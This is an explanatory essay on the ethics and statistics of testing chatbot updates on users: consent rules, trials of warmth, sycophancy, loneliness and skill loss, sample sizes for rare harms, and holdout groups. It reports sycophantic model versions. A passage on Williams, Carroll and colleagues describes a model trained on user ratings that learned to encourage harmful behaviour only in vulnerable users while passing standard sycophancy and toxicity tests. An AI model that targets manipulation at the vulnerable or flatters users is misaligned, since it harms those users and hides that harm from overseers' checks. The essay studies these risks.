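The legal scholar Ryan Calo worried that companies sometimes experiment to extract more money from customers. Meyer describes a well-designed experiment at the casino company Caesars that benefited only the company. Its chief executive, Gary Loveman, wanted to know whether gamblers would notice if a slot machine kept 7% of their money instead of 5%. He placed both kinds on the casino floor, and customers used them equally often. Caesars then made 7% the standard, and a decade later the change had brought in over $300 million in profit.

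Meyer considers engagement a reasonable though imperfect sign that people enjoy an online product. It is imperfect because people can enjoy something and still wish they used it less. She warns that companies can learn when their customers are most likely to give in to temptation. A chatbot company could learn this by testing which replies keep people talking late at night.

Critics also called Koko's use of AI an experiment, although it was more like an untested launch. Koko is a service through which volunteers send short messages to people in distress. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced that it had supported about 4,000 people with the help of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Volunteers could have GPT-3 draft their replies, and the feature had produced about 30,000 messages. Recipients rated these messages more highly than those that volunteers wrote alone, and response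 times fell by half. But Koko soon withdrew the feature, and Morris said it no longer worked once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages. He later added that the feature was opt-in and that everyone had known about it.

Morris did not describe any random assignment. If volunteers used GPT-3 mainly for the easier requests, that alone could explain the better ratings. A rating also does not show whether the recipient felt better the next day. Koko could have answered both questions with a controlled trial and a follow-up questionnaire, and the trial would have given it an occasion to explain the feature to everyone involved.

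### Why US research rules rarely apply

The main US rules for research on people, known as the Common Rule, require much of what these critics want. Researchers must normally obtain informed consent. An institutional review board, a committee that must include someone from outside the institution, must also approve the study and judge whether its risks are reasonable relative to its benefits. Meyer's 2018 chapter explains why a typical product test doesn't have to meet these requirements.

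The rules cover research that 15 federal departments and agencies conduct or fund. Most universities have extended them to all their studies of people, but a company spending its own money doesn't have to follow them. Similar rules apply to research on drugs and medical devices.

The definition of research also excludes many tests, because it covers only systematic investigations designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A company that only wants to improve its own product is doing quality improvement, even if a researcher would run the same test. Meyer points out that if Facebook had written up its emotion experiment differently, or never published it, the rules would not have applied even to an organization they normally bind.

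A study of existing data may also fall outside the rules because it legally involves no human subjects. This can happen when the records carry code numbers and the analysts have agreed never to see the key that links the codes to names. A company's researchers could therefore analyse millions of coded conversations without approval. The exception would not cover assigning users to a different version of the product, because that is an intervention.

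Even if the rules did apply, boards could waive consent for some low-risk studies, and many product tests would probably qualify. Boards are also not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board could therefore approve a safe two-week test of a more compelling chatbot without considering how the chatbot might affect society.

These rules apply to studies, so a company that changes a product for a billion people without studying the effects has nothing for a board to review. Other laws may still govern the product itself. Meyer cites Tom Beauchamp, the philosopher who drafted the Belmont Report, which states the principles behind the research rules. Beauchamp has argued that separating research from ordinary practice overprotects research subjects and underprotects patients. Simply extending the Common Rule to companies might make the imbalance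 worse. Meyer expects that companies would relabel their research as quality improvement and the public would learn less.

### Where the argument fails

Assigning users at random is fair only if both options are acceptable for everyone. Medical researchers traditionally require equipoise, which means that the relevant experts as a group do not know which treatment is better, though some ethicists dispute this standard. If a company has good evidence that an update harms people, assigning some users to it at random is wrong. Releasing it to everyone is worse, but the company can also choose not to release it. Meyer agrees that testing does not make an unethical practice acceptable. If Facebook wanted to tilt an election with its news feed, the right response would be to stop the company rather than measure how well the attempt worked.

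The evidence is usually less clear. If expert testers only suspect that a new model is too flattering, the company should run an offline evaluation before it tries the model on customers. If the company is still uncertain after that, it has a better reason to run a trial on live users.

A company may also be uncertain how an update will affect the average user but have good reason to fear that it will harm a particular group. An update that makes a chatbot more agreeable might please most people and still be dangerous for someone with paranoid delusions. Leaving at-risk people out of the trial would protect them while it lasted, but the trial would then provide no evidence about them, so a good result would not justify releasing the update to them.

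The argument also fails when the trial does not measure harm. The A/B test before the April 2025 ChatGPT update recorded whether users liked the new version, and they did. Such a test exposes some users to the change and then gives the company a reason to expose everyone else. It may be worse than an untested launch if people ignore their doubts because the results are favourable.

The same test could have recorded more, so this is not an argument against random assignment. Once a company has divided users into two groups, it can score a sample of answers for flattery at little extra cost, as OpenAI later did with GPT-5, or send both groups a short questionnaire about sleep and mood. But someone has to specify beforehand which result would stop the launch. Otherwise the company can collect evidence of harm and still base its decision on the approval ratings.

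### When waiting for a trial may hurt people

Sometimes the version already in use is the dangerous one. Insisting on a trial of the fix would then leave people with a product that the company believes is harming them.

An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose a chatbot causes 100 serious harms a week. Its maker has a fix that it believes has a 90% chance of reducing them to 20 a week and a 10% chance of raising them to 300. If everyone gets the fix, the expected number is:

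0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 300 = 48 harms a week

The company can give the fix to everyone now, run a four-week trial on half its users, or release the fix to 95% of users and keep 5% on the old version for four weeks. We assume that either comparison shows which version is safer and that the company then gives everyone that version. We also assume that without a comparison, the company would never notice if the fix backfired.

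| Choice | Expected harms in the first four weeks | Expected harms per week afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fix for everyone | 192 | 48 |
| Fix for half the users | 296 | 28 |
| Fix for 95% of users | 202 | 28 |

The half-and-half trial results in 104 additional harms in the first month, and it takes just over five weeks after that to make up for them. Releasing the fix to 95% of users results in only about 10 additional harms and makes up for them within a week, but the remaining 5% may be too small a group to reveal a rare harm.

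The better total is not enough to justify the experiment to the 5%. The company expects them to be harmed at about twice the rate of everyone else, and it leaves them at that higher risk for the sake of future users. If the harm is as serious as suicide, that is very hard to defend without their consent. The company could instead release the fix in random order over a few days, so that nobody waits long, and compare those who have it with those still waiting. It could also give each user one of two promising fixes at random. That would show which works better, but not whether either improves on the old version.

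Withdrawing a faulty update needs less testing than introducing a new fix, because the company already has experience with the version it restores. OpenAI was right not to run a trial before reversing the April 2025 update, although the older version also turned out to be too flattering.

A fix can also do harm. If a company instructed its chatbot to end every conversation in which a user mentions suicide, the number of dangerous replies would fall, but some desperate people might lose the only conversation they were having. Meyer and colleagues give a milder example. The education company Pearson randomly assigned students at different schools to versions of its software with or without encouraging messages, and students who didn't see the messages attempted more problems.

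A company that skips a trial because a change is urgent should therefore still measure its effects. It can start monitoring for harm the day it ships the change and set a date to review the results. Urgency is also a poor reason to skip a trial of changes such as a friendlier tone or a shorter thinking time, since nobody is harmed while the company tests them.

### Is there a duty to learn?

Ruth Faden and colleagues argue that hospitals should become learning health systems, which continuously study routine care and use the results to improve it. Meyer (2019) draws on this work in a talk also titled *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*. She argues that health systems, businesses, schools and governments often have an ethical obligation to experiment because they control who gets which policy.

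People can support this idea in general and still object to specific trials. At Geisinger, a large US health system, 98% of respondents in a staff survey agreed that the evidence showed a learning health system was necessary for safe and effective care. But when Meyer and colleagues described specific trials to Geisinger's health professionals, the professionals disapproved of them about as strongly as the general public did.

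There is a good case for extending the obligation to chatbot companies. Outside researchers can recruit volunteers, but only the company can assign millions of ordinary users to different versions of its product. Meyer thinks the company would be exploiting its users if it had credible but inconclusive signs of harm and declined to investigate.

A hospital, however, has a professional duty to act in its patients' interests. A chatbot company also answers to investors and may prefer to learn how to increase daily use. Its duty to learn exists for the users' sake, so it cannot justify experiments aimed at increasing use. The duty applies to studies of whether the product is hurting people, and the company needs some independent check on which studies qualify. Calo favours review boards for companies' research on consumers. Meyer also supports prior review of research done without consent, and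 sees an advantage in reviewers from outside the company, because insiders share its interests and outlook.

Meyer also thinks that if a company runs a trial without consent, finds something important and doesn't change the product, it must sometimes at least publish the result so that users can decide whether to keep using it. She praises Riot Games, the maker of the online game League of Legends, for being unusually open about its experiments on reducing harassment, though it didn't seek informed consent for each one. OpenAI has been less open about its experiments with thinking time.

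## What have controlled trials found about chatbots' effects on users?

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists several controlled trials that followed chatbot users for weeks, one of which OpenAI helped to run. The average effects so far are small, and many are too small to detect. Trials have found effects more often on people's attachment to the chatbot, their social lives and their unaided performance than on their general well-being.

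Researchers usually report these effects in standard deviations, comparing the difference between two groups with how much individuals vary. If one group scores 0.2 standard deviations below another, a random member of the first has about a 56% chance of scoring lower than a random member of the second, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

### Comparing versions of a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, impersonal topics, such as whether remote work improves productivity, or whatever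 they liked. The trial measured loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

The first reports described several differences between the groups. In OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), voice was associated with better well-being when people used it briefly and with worse outcomes when they used it for long periods every day. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, less dependence. The updated version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

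The early findings may have been fragile because some of them depended on how long people used the chatbot. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, found, after adjusting for time spent, that voice users fared better. But participants chose how long to use the chatbot after the random assignment. People who chose to talk for an hour may differ from people who chose to type for an hour, and random assignment no longer balances the two groups.

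The updated result is evidence against the fear that a more engaging voice would seriously harm the average user within a month, but it does not prove that the modes are equally safe. If participants were split equally among the three modes, each had about 327, which is probably too few to reliably detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of a chatbot that differed in warmth. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and built a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. The trait was relationship-seeking, which included joking, simulating emotion and claiming personal experiences. The versions ranged from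 −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (intensely warm).

The trial assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. A one-day A/B test would therefore have overstated how much more engaging users found the relationship-seeking versions, although a month-long test would still have shown them ahead.

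Users grew more attached even as the appeal faded. Averaged over the month, users of the warm versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and felt 10 points better understood. They also ended the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. But they did not find the warm versions any more helpful, and Kirk and colleagues detected no effect on emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being) or social health (loneliness and social ties). The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which is good evidence that warmth made little difference to the average person's emotional health over four weeks.

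The researchers also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which they regard as an early signal of dependency. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. Roughly one more person showed it for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The evidence for this increase is borderline, because a test that looked only for an increase gave a p-value of 0.025. The evidence was stronger for warmth combined with emotional topics, with one more person showing the pattern for every 11. The researchers identified the pattern from the slopes of participants' ratings, not from a diagnosis.

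Engagement and attachment both peaked at moderate warmth, around +0.5, because the most intense version put people off. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28. On the study's curves, an update that made a typical chatbot somewhat warmer would increase both its ratings and users' attachment to it.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of sycophancy, the fault in the April 2025 update. The researchers used prompts to make three versions of GPT-4o. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. They assigned 1,364 US adults to one of these versions or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were asked to have 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks, and 84% completed all of them. Of those without a chatbot, 90%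 completed the study's two surveys.

People who talked to the sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They spent no less time with other people. They also came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for personal advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

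The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of the trial's four primary outcomes, though those two results look worrying together. The three outcomes were how well participants felt other people understood them, how open they were to being wrong, and how favourably they rated themselves. Social satisfaction was a planned but exploratory measure. The researchers also chose topics where flattery could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, and removed affirming language from the neutral version. Both choices probably made the contrast sharper than in an ordinary update. On the other hand, the chatbot forgot each conversation, and three weeks is a short time in a friendship.

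In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels. Of these, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic version, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. A company that chose by user preference would probably have picked the sycophantic version, the one that left people less satisfied with their social lives.

### Does heavy use make people lonelier?

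In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. The researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so the link may be confounded.

An invented example shows how large a gap confounding can create. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 participants have a bad month, perhaps after a break-up, and 120 of them become heavy users. Of the other 800, only 80 do. People having a bad month score 3 on a loneliness scale, everyone else scores 2, and the chatbot affects nobody:

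average for heavy users = (120 × 3 + 80 × 2) / 200 = 2.6

average for light users = (80 × 3 + 720 × 2) / 800 = 2.1

The heavy users look half a point lonelier, although using the chatbot had no effect on them. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the study would not fix this, because the break-up happened after that measurement. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed up 439 users and linked sustained companionship with a chatbot to lower well-being, and the same caution applies to that finding.

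Researchers have to randomise chatbot use to learn whether it causes loneliness. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to go without AI assistants for either 14 days (306 people) or one day (319 people). The researchers blocked more than 30 assistants to enforce the breaks.

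Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. That group also reported more social support and more in-person interactions, but there was no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being. Treating ChatGPT as a friend probably doesn't explain the result, because most participants used it mainly for productivity. Some wrote that they had started asking relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have put to the chatbot. If that explains the result, an update that makes a chatbot more useful could leave people slightly lonelier even if all its answers are good, and testing those answers wouldn't detect the effect.

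The trial only weakly supports the idea that heavy use is the problem. People who had spent more time with AI each day did not benefit more from stopping, but those who had held an account for longer did. Participants also knew which group they were in, so some may have made an effort to socialise because they had agreed to a break from AI.

Two weeks after the break ended, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the others, by 0.16 standard deviations. This result is less certain because only 442 people answered the follow-up survey (76% of the 14-day group and 66% of the others). If the people who didn't answer differed in loneliness between the two groups, the comparison could be wrong in either direction.

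### Do people follow a chatbot's advice, and does it help them?

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested a single conversation instead of weeks of use. They asked 2,302 UK residents to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed their health, career or relationships with versions of the chatbot that had different instructions, such as a safety-oriented prompt or personal information about the user. A ninth group talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

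By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even when the stakes were high, more than 60% reported following it. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have wanted to look consistent. Still, the results suggest that a change in a chatbot's advice would soon change what many of its users do.

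The chatbot's advice did not make people measurably better off. Those who discussed a personal matter felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies, so those who act on advice may have been more ready to change.

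The trial also shows why a count of users who get worse needs a comparison group. Between the first session and the follow-up, roughly 6–8% of participants in each group scored noticeably worse on short questionnaires about depression or anxiety. The rate was much the same in the hobby group as among people who had asked for personal advice. Without the hobby group, a company might have concluded that the advice was harming people. But the hobby group had also used a chatbot, so the comparison cannot show whether chatbots in general affect these rates.

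Some differences between the groups resemble real product changes. Chatbots given users' personal information, as a memory feature would provide, persuaded slightly more people to follow their advice (77.7%, compared with 73.6% for chatbots without it). Their users also reported slightly higher well-being at the follow-up. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, however, memory mostly had no effect. The safety-oriented prompt in the advice trial did not detectably change how often the model gave harmful advice.

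No participant saw that advice, because Luettgau and colleagues ran every reply through a filter that caught potentially harmful ones and had the model write another. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one such reply. Using it was the right choice ethically, but it means they tested a safer product than plain GPT-4o.

### What happens to people's skills?

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested what people could do after a chatbot was taken away. Such a test can show whether a chatbot is making its users less capable, which measures of mood and loneliness would not.

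In the first experiment, 354 people in the United States solved fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for 12 problems and then lost it without warning, while the other worked unaided throughout. On three final problems, the GPT-5 group solved 57% and the unaided group 74%, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The GPT-5 group also skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the unaided group, although there was no penalty for wrong answers.

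Much of that gap may come from how the researchers excluded participants. They removed people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone with AI who could not do fractions could reach three by copying the chatbot's answers. The exclusions removed 3% of the group with AI and 26% of the group without it, so weaker participants probably remained only in the group with AI.

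Liu and colleagues noticed this and repeated the experiment with 667 people, who all took a short test without AI first. This time they excluded about 12% of each group. On the final problems, people who had used AI solved 71% and the others 77%, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The AI group skipped 10% and the others 7%, a smaller gap than before that could easily be due to chance. They report that the overall pattern also held in a third experiment, on reading comprehension. AI assistance therefore seems to reduce unaided performance soon afterwards, but the fractions experiments are weaker evidence that it makes people give up.

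How people used the chatbot may matter too. In the second experiment, participants who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who said they asked for hints or clarifications. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between heavy and light users. An experiment with secondary school students by Bastani and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, provides better evidence. Practising mathematics with GPT-4 left students worse at working alone, but a version designed as a tutor partly avoided this harm.

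A session of about 15 minutes cannot show whether people permanently lose a skill. The group without AI had just practised on the earlier problems, and a day of ordinary work might close the gap, but a year of relying on AI might also leave people much further behind. Paying everyone in the first two experiments would have cost about $3,200 at the advertised rates, so a company could afford to bring the same people back months later.

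### Could any of these trials have served as a release test?

A release test would compare the product in use with its planned replacement, include the people most likely to be harmed, and last long enough for the harm to appear. None of these trials does all three.

| Trial | Did it compare versions? | Who took part? | How long did they use or go without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Yes, text and two voices | Adults in the United States | Four weeks |
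| Kirk and colleagues | Yes, five levels of warmth | A cross-section of UK adults | Four weeks |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes, with exaggerated differences | A cross-section of US adults | Three weeks |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Yes, eight sets of instructions | A cross-section of UK residents | 20 minutes, with a later follow-up |
| Liu and colleagues | No, AI against no AI | Paid online volunteers | About 15 minutes |
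| Zhao and colleagues | No, a long break against a short one | Regular ChatGPT users | Two weeks without AI, with a later follow-up |

The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to testing a product update. A company could use much the same design, replacing the steered models with its current chatbot and the planned update. In that trial, the warm versions scored better on engagement and worse on attachment, with no detectable change in health. A company could read those results as a reason to launch or to wait, so it would have to decide beforehand which outcomes mattered more.

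Finding the right participants is harder. Cross-sections of the population contain few people who are in crisis or prone to delusions, and Luettgau and colleagues avoided studying crisis use, partly for safety reasons. Zhao and colleagues recruited regular users, but only those willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people tend to behave differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations.

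A trial's average result can hide effects on a small group of users. Phang and colleagues found that a small number of users accounted for most of the emotional conversations with ChatGPT. In their survey, the heaviest users of its voice mode also reported slightly more distress than others when the model's voice or personality changed. An update is most likely to upset these people, and a trial of a thousand ordinary adults may include very few of them. Detecting rare harms such as psychosis would take far more participants than any of these trials had.

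In trials lasting three or four weeks, the appeal of a warm chatbot faded while users' attachment to it grew. Trials this short may miss slower effects, such as weakened friendships or lost skills. But OpenAI changed ChatGPT so often in early 2026 that a four-week trial of each change would have overlapped with several others.

A company could reserve such trials for changes to a chatbot's personality, and could learn something useful even if they finished after launch. If OpenAI had begun a four-week trial on 27 March 2025, when it released GG, the milder of the two sycophantic versions, the trial would have ended on 24 April, the day OpenAI began releasing HH. OpenAI would then have had some evidence of GG's effects on users when it withdrew HH a few days later and went back to GG.

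## Why can an A/B test miss harms that are rare or slow?

The trials described so far had a few thousand participants at most, but a chatbot company can put millions of its users into an A/B test. A test of that size can detect harms that academic trials can't. It can still miss an injury that affects one person in 100,000, and if it ends after a week, it will miss most of a harm that takes months to develop.

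### What if nobody in the test comes to harm?

Suppose 10,000 people try an update and none of them suffers a particular serious harm. The update could still be dangerous. If each person's risk is *p*, the chance that all *n* people escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 people, it gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, there would be 270,000 cases among the 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week in early 2026.

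*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) state the rule more intuitively, saying that if there are no cases among *n* patients, there could quite possibly be three among another *n*.

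The rule gives only an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. It holds only if the testers resemble later users and somebody would have noticed a case. It is also little help with harms such as depression, because some of the 10,000 would have become depressed even without the update. To find out whether the update causes more cases, the company has to compare a group that has it with a group that doesn't.

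### How many people does a test need?

The answer depends on how common the harm is and how much the update changes it. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for comparing two proportions. If a share *p*₁ of users suffer the harm with the old version and *p*₂ with the new one, each group needs:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

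The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the update had no effect, 5% of such tests would still show a difference. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the difference is real, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it.

Take a sign of distress that appears in the conversations of 0.15% of users a week, OpenAI's estimate for signs of suicidal planning or intent. If an update raises the rate by a tenth, to 0.165%, each group needs:

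*n* = 7.85 × (0.001498 + 0.001647) / 0.00015² ≈ 1.1 million people

The same formula gives the number of people needed in each group for other harms:

| Harm and its rate with the old version | To detect a 10% rise | To detect a 50% rise | To detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loneliness in a survey, 4% | 39,000 | 1,900 | 550 |
| Sign of distress in conversations, 0.15% a week | 1.1 million | 52,000 | 16,000 |
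| Serious event, 1 in 10,000 a month | 16.5 million | 780,000 | 240,000 |
| Serious event, 1 in 100,000 a month | 165 million | 7.8 million | 2.4 million |

A company the size of OpenAI can therefore test directly for modest changes in anything it can measure in at least one user in 1,000. Two groups of 1.1 million people together make up about 0.25% of 900 million users. The test would be well worth running, because if 0.15% of users show a sign each week, a 10% rise would mean 135,000 more people showing it every week.

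An A/B test can't realistically detect a small rise in a very rare event. If 1 in 100,000 users has a psychotic episode each month, a 10% rise among 900 million users means 900 more episodes a month. Detecting that rise within a month would take a test on 330 million people, half of them using the new version. Giving an untested update to 165 million people is hardly different from launching it. A company could detect a doubling with far fewer people, but only if it learned about the episodes, most of which would happen outside the chat.

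Smaller companies have more trouble detecting these harms. A companion app that split a million users evenly between two versions could expect about five such episodes a month in each group, and might well miss even a tripling of that number.

A test with too few people tends to give a reassuring result even when the change does harm. With 100,000 people in each group, a test would detect the 10% rise in signs of distress only about 13% of the time. Gan notes that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one, and that the statistics alone cannot show which. A company that reports "no significant increase in harm" should therefore also report the smallest increase it could have detected.

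Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) note in *Statistical primer* that halving the size of the effect to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. When a study can't recruit enough, they suggest pooling data with others or counting several outcomes together. A chatbot company could count psychotic episodes, psychiatric admissions and suicide attempts as one outcome. If the combined rate were 1 in 10,000 a month, the company would need 16.5 million people in each group, instead of 165 million, to detect a 10% rise. But if the update affected only psychotic episodes, the combined rate would rise by much less than 10%, and the company would lose most of this advantage.

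### When the average hides a small group

An update can improve the average while badly hurting a few people. Suppose 98% of users gain 0.05 points on a well-being scale and the other 2% lose a full point:

average change = 0.98 × 0.05 − 0.02 × 1 = +0.029

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, show how training can produce this pattern. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model played a therapist, and the users told it about temptations such as drug use. In one version, only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging them, and background notes hinted that these users were gullible or overdependent on the therapist. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the others appropriate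 advice.

The manipulative models in the study often scored little or no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how often such manipulation happens in real products. But it shows that a model trained on ratings can single out the people who are easiest to harm, so an average over all users is a poor safety check.

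The remedy is to analyse vulnerable users separately, which requires a larger test. Gan calculates that detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 394 people in each group. If vulnerable people make up 2% of users, each group needs about 19,700 users to include 394 vulnerable ones. The company can easily run a test that large, provided it can identify vulnerable users in advance.

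The company has to classify people as vulnerable using information from before the test. Suppose it instead labelled people vulnerable if they mentioned loneliness during the test. A warmer chatbot might prompt more people to mention it, and the groups labelled vulnerable under the two versions would then contain different kinds of people.

If the company can't identify the vulnerable users, it can still compare the share of users in each arm of the test who got much worse. In the example above, 2% of users on the new version would lose a full point, and a count of large declines would reveal them even though the average rose.

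### What happens after a short test ends?

Most tests end too soon to measure slow effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants' estimates of the typical length of a test ranged from three days to three months. The report also cites a survey of 13 organisations, which found that most tests lasted two weeks or less.

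Early results can mislead because people react to novelty. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a Microsoft test on the MSN home page that replaced a button for the Outlook website with one for the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, which looked like a success, but the increase shrank rapidly day by day. Microsoft's researchers believe that people kept clicking because they expected the button to open their email as before. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying its users.

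In the opposite pattern, called a primacy effect, the effect of a change grows as people gradually adopt it. Both patterns can happen at once, as in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, where the appeal of a warm chatbot faded while users' attachment to it increased.

A growing effect can be almost invisible at first. Participants in the workshop reported that when a social media company changes how it ranks posts, the effect on daily use takes around a month to reach half its final size. Suppose an update causes harm that develops at the same pace and then levels off:

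share of the final effect after *t* days = 1 − 2^(−*t*/30)

The harm reaches 15% of its full size after seven days, 28% after 14 days and 88% after 90 days. The number of people needed to detect it is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so detecting it on day seven would take about 45 times as many people as detecting it at full size.

In a well-known study of slow effects in online products, Google examined whether people who saw many poor ads on its search page would learn to ignore ads altogether. A test lasting a few days would show only that more ads brought in more clicks. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains that even running the test for months was not enough, because the change in people's habits was small and seasonal swings or other updates to the search engine could hide it.

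They solved this problem by showing both groups of users identical pages at the end. Until then, typically for about three months, one group had seen the altered ads and the other had seen the usual ones. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what people had learned during those months.

To track the learning as it happened, the researchers also showed the altered ads to a new random group of users each day. They compared each new group with people who had been seeing the altered ads for weeks. Both groups saw the same ads that day, so only their past experience differed.

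Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, the method detected a gradual drift in people's willingness to click towards a new level. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked caused this drift. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half over two years and reports that both users and the business benefited.

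A chatbot company could use this design to test for loss of skill. It could give programmers either the old or the new version for three months, then ask both groups to find bugs in code without help. If the group with the new version did worse, the cause would be the months of using it, since both groups would take the test under the same conditions.

Google had a commercial reason to look for ad blindness, because it earns nothing from people who ignore ads. A company has less incentive to look for a slow harm that doesn't reduce use.

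### How often do early results turn out to be wrong?

A change's long-run effect is sometimes the opposite of its early effect. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook test that sent people only the most relevant notifications. Time spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group. In another Facebook test, users whose feeds had fewer protections against low-quality content were more active after one month but less active after two years.

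The workshop participants nevertheless thought that such reversals were rare, and that they seemed more common than they were because they made interesting papers. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. Microsoft researchers reported that they could find no test in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

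This is good evidence that short usage tests usually predict the direction of later usage. It doesn't show whether the extra use is good for people. Sigerson and colleagues also acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies tend to stop tests with obviously bad early results, so they rarely learn how those results would have developed.

An effect can also change greatly in size without changing direction. The music service Pandora varied the number of audio ads its listeners heard for 21 months. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) reports that listeners were three times as sensitive to ads as a one-month test would have suggested. A harm that seems tolerable after a month may not be tolerable if it later triples.

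### Keeping some users on the old version

A holdout group makes longer comparisons possible. Since 2013, Facebook has randomly assigned a small share of new accounts to see almost no ads, and by 2022 this group made up 0.5% of all users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, several of whom worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, used the group to test whether ads made Facebook less valuable to people. In 2022 they asked 53,166 users in 13 countries whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a sum of money, and randomly chose some of them to receive a real offer.

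The median user wanted $31.95 in the group without ads and $31.04 in the group with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study would probably have detected a difference of $3.18 or more. But people with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, so a company that measured value by time spent would have concluded that ads made the product worse. Having a holdout group let the researchers test that conclusion with a survey, and a chatbot company could survey its own holdout group about sleep, friendships or mood.

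A holdout group also helps detect rare harms, because cases accumulate. If OpenAI kept 0.5% of 900 million users on an old version, the group would contain 4.5 million people. For an event that happens to 1 in 100,000 people a month, the expected number of cases in the group would be 45 in the first month, enough to detect a rise of about 42% among everyone else. After a year it would be 540, enough to detect a rise of about 12%.

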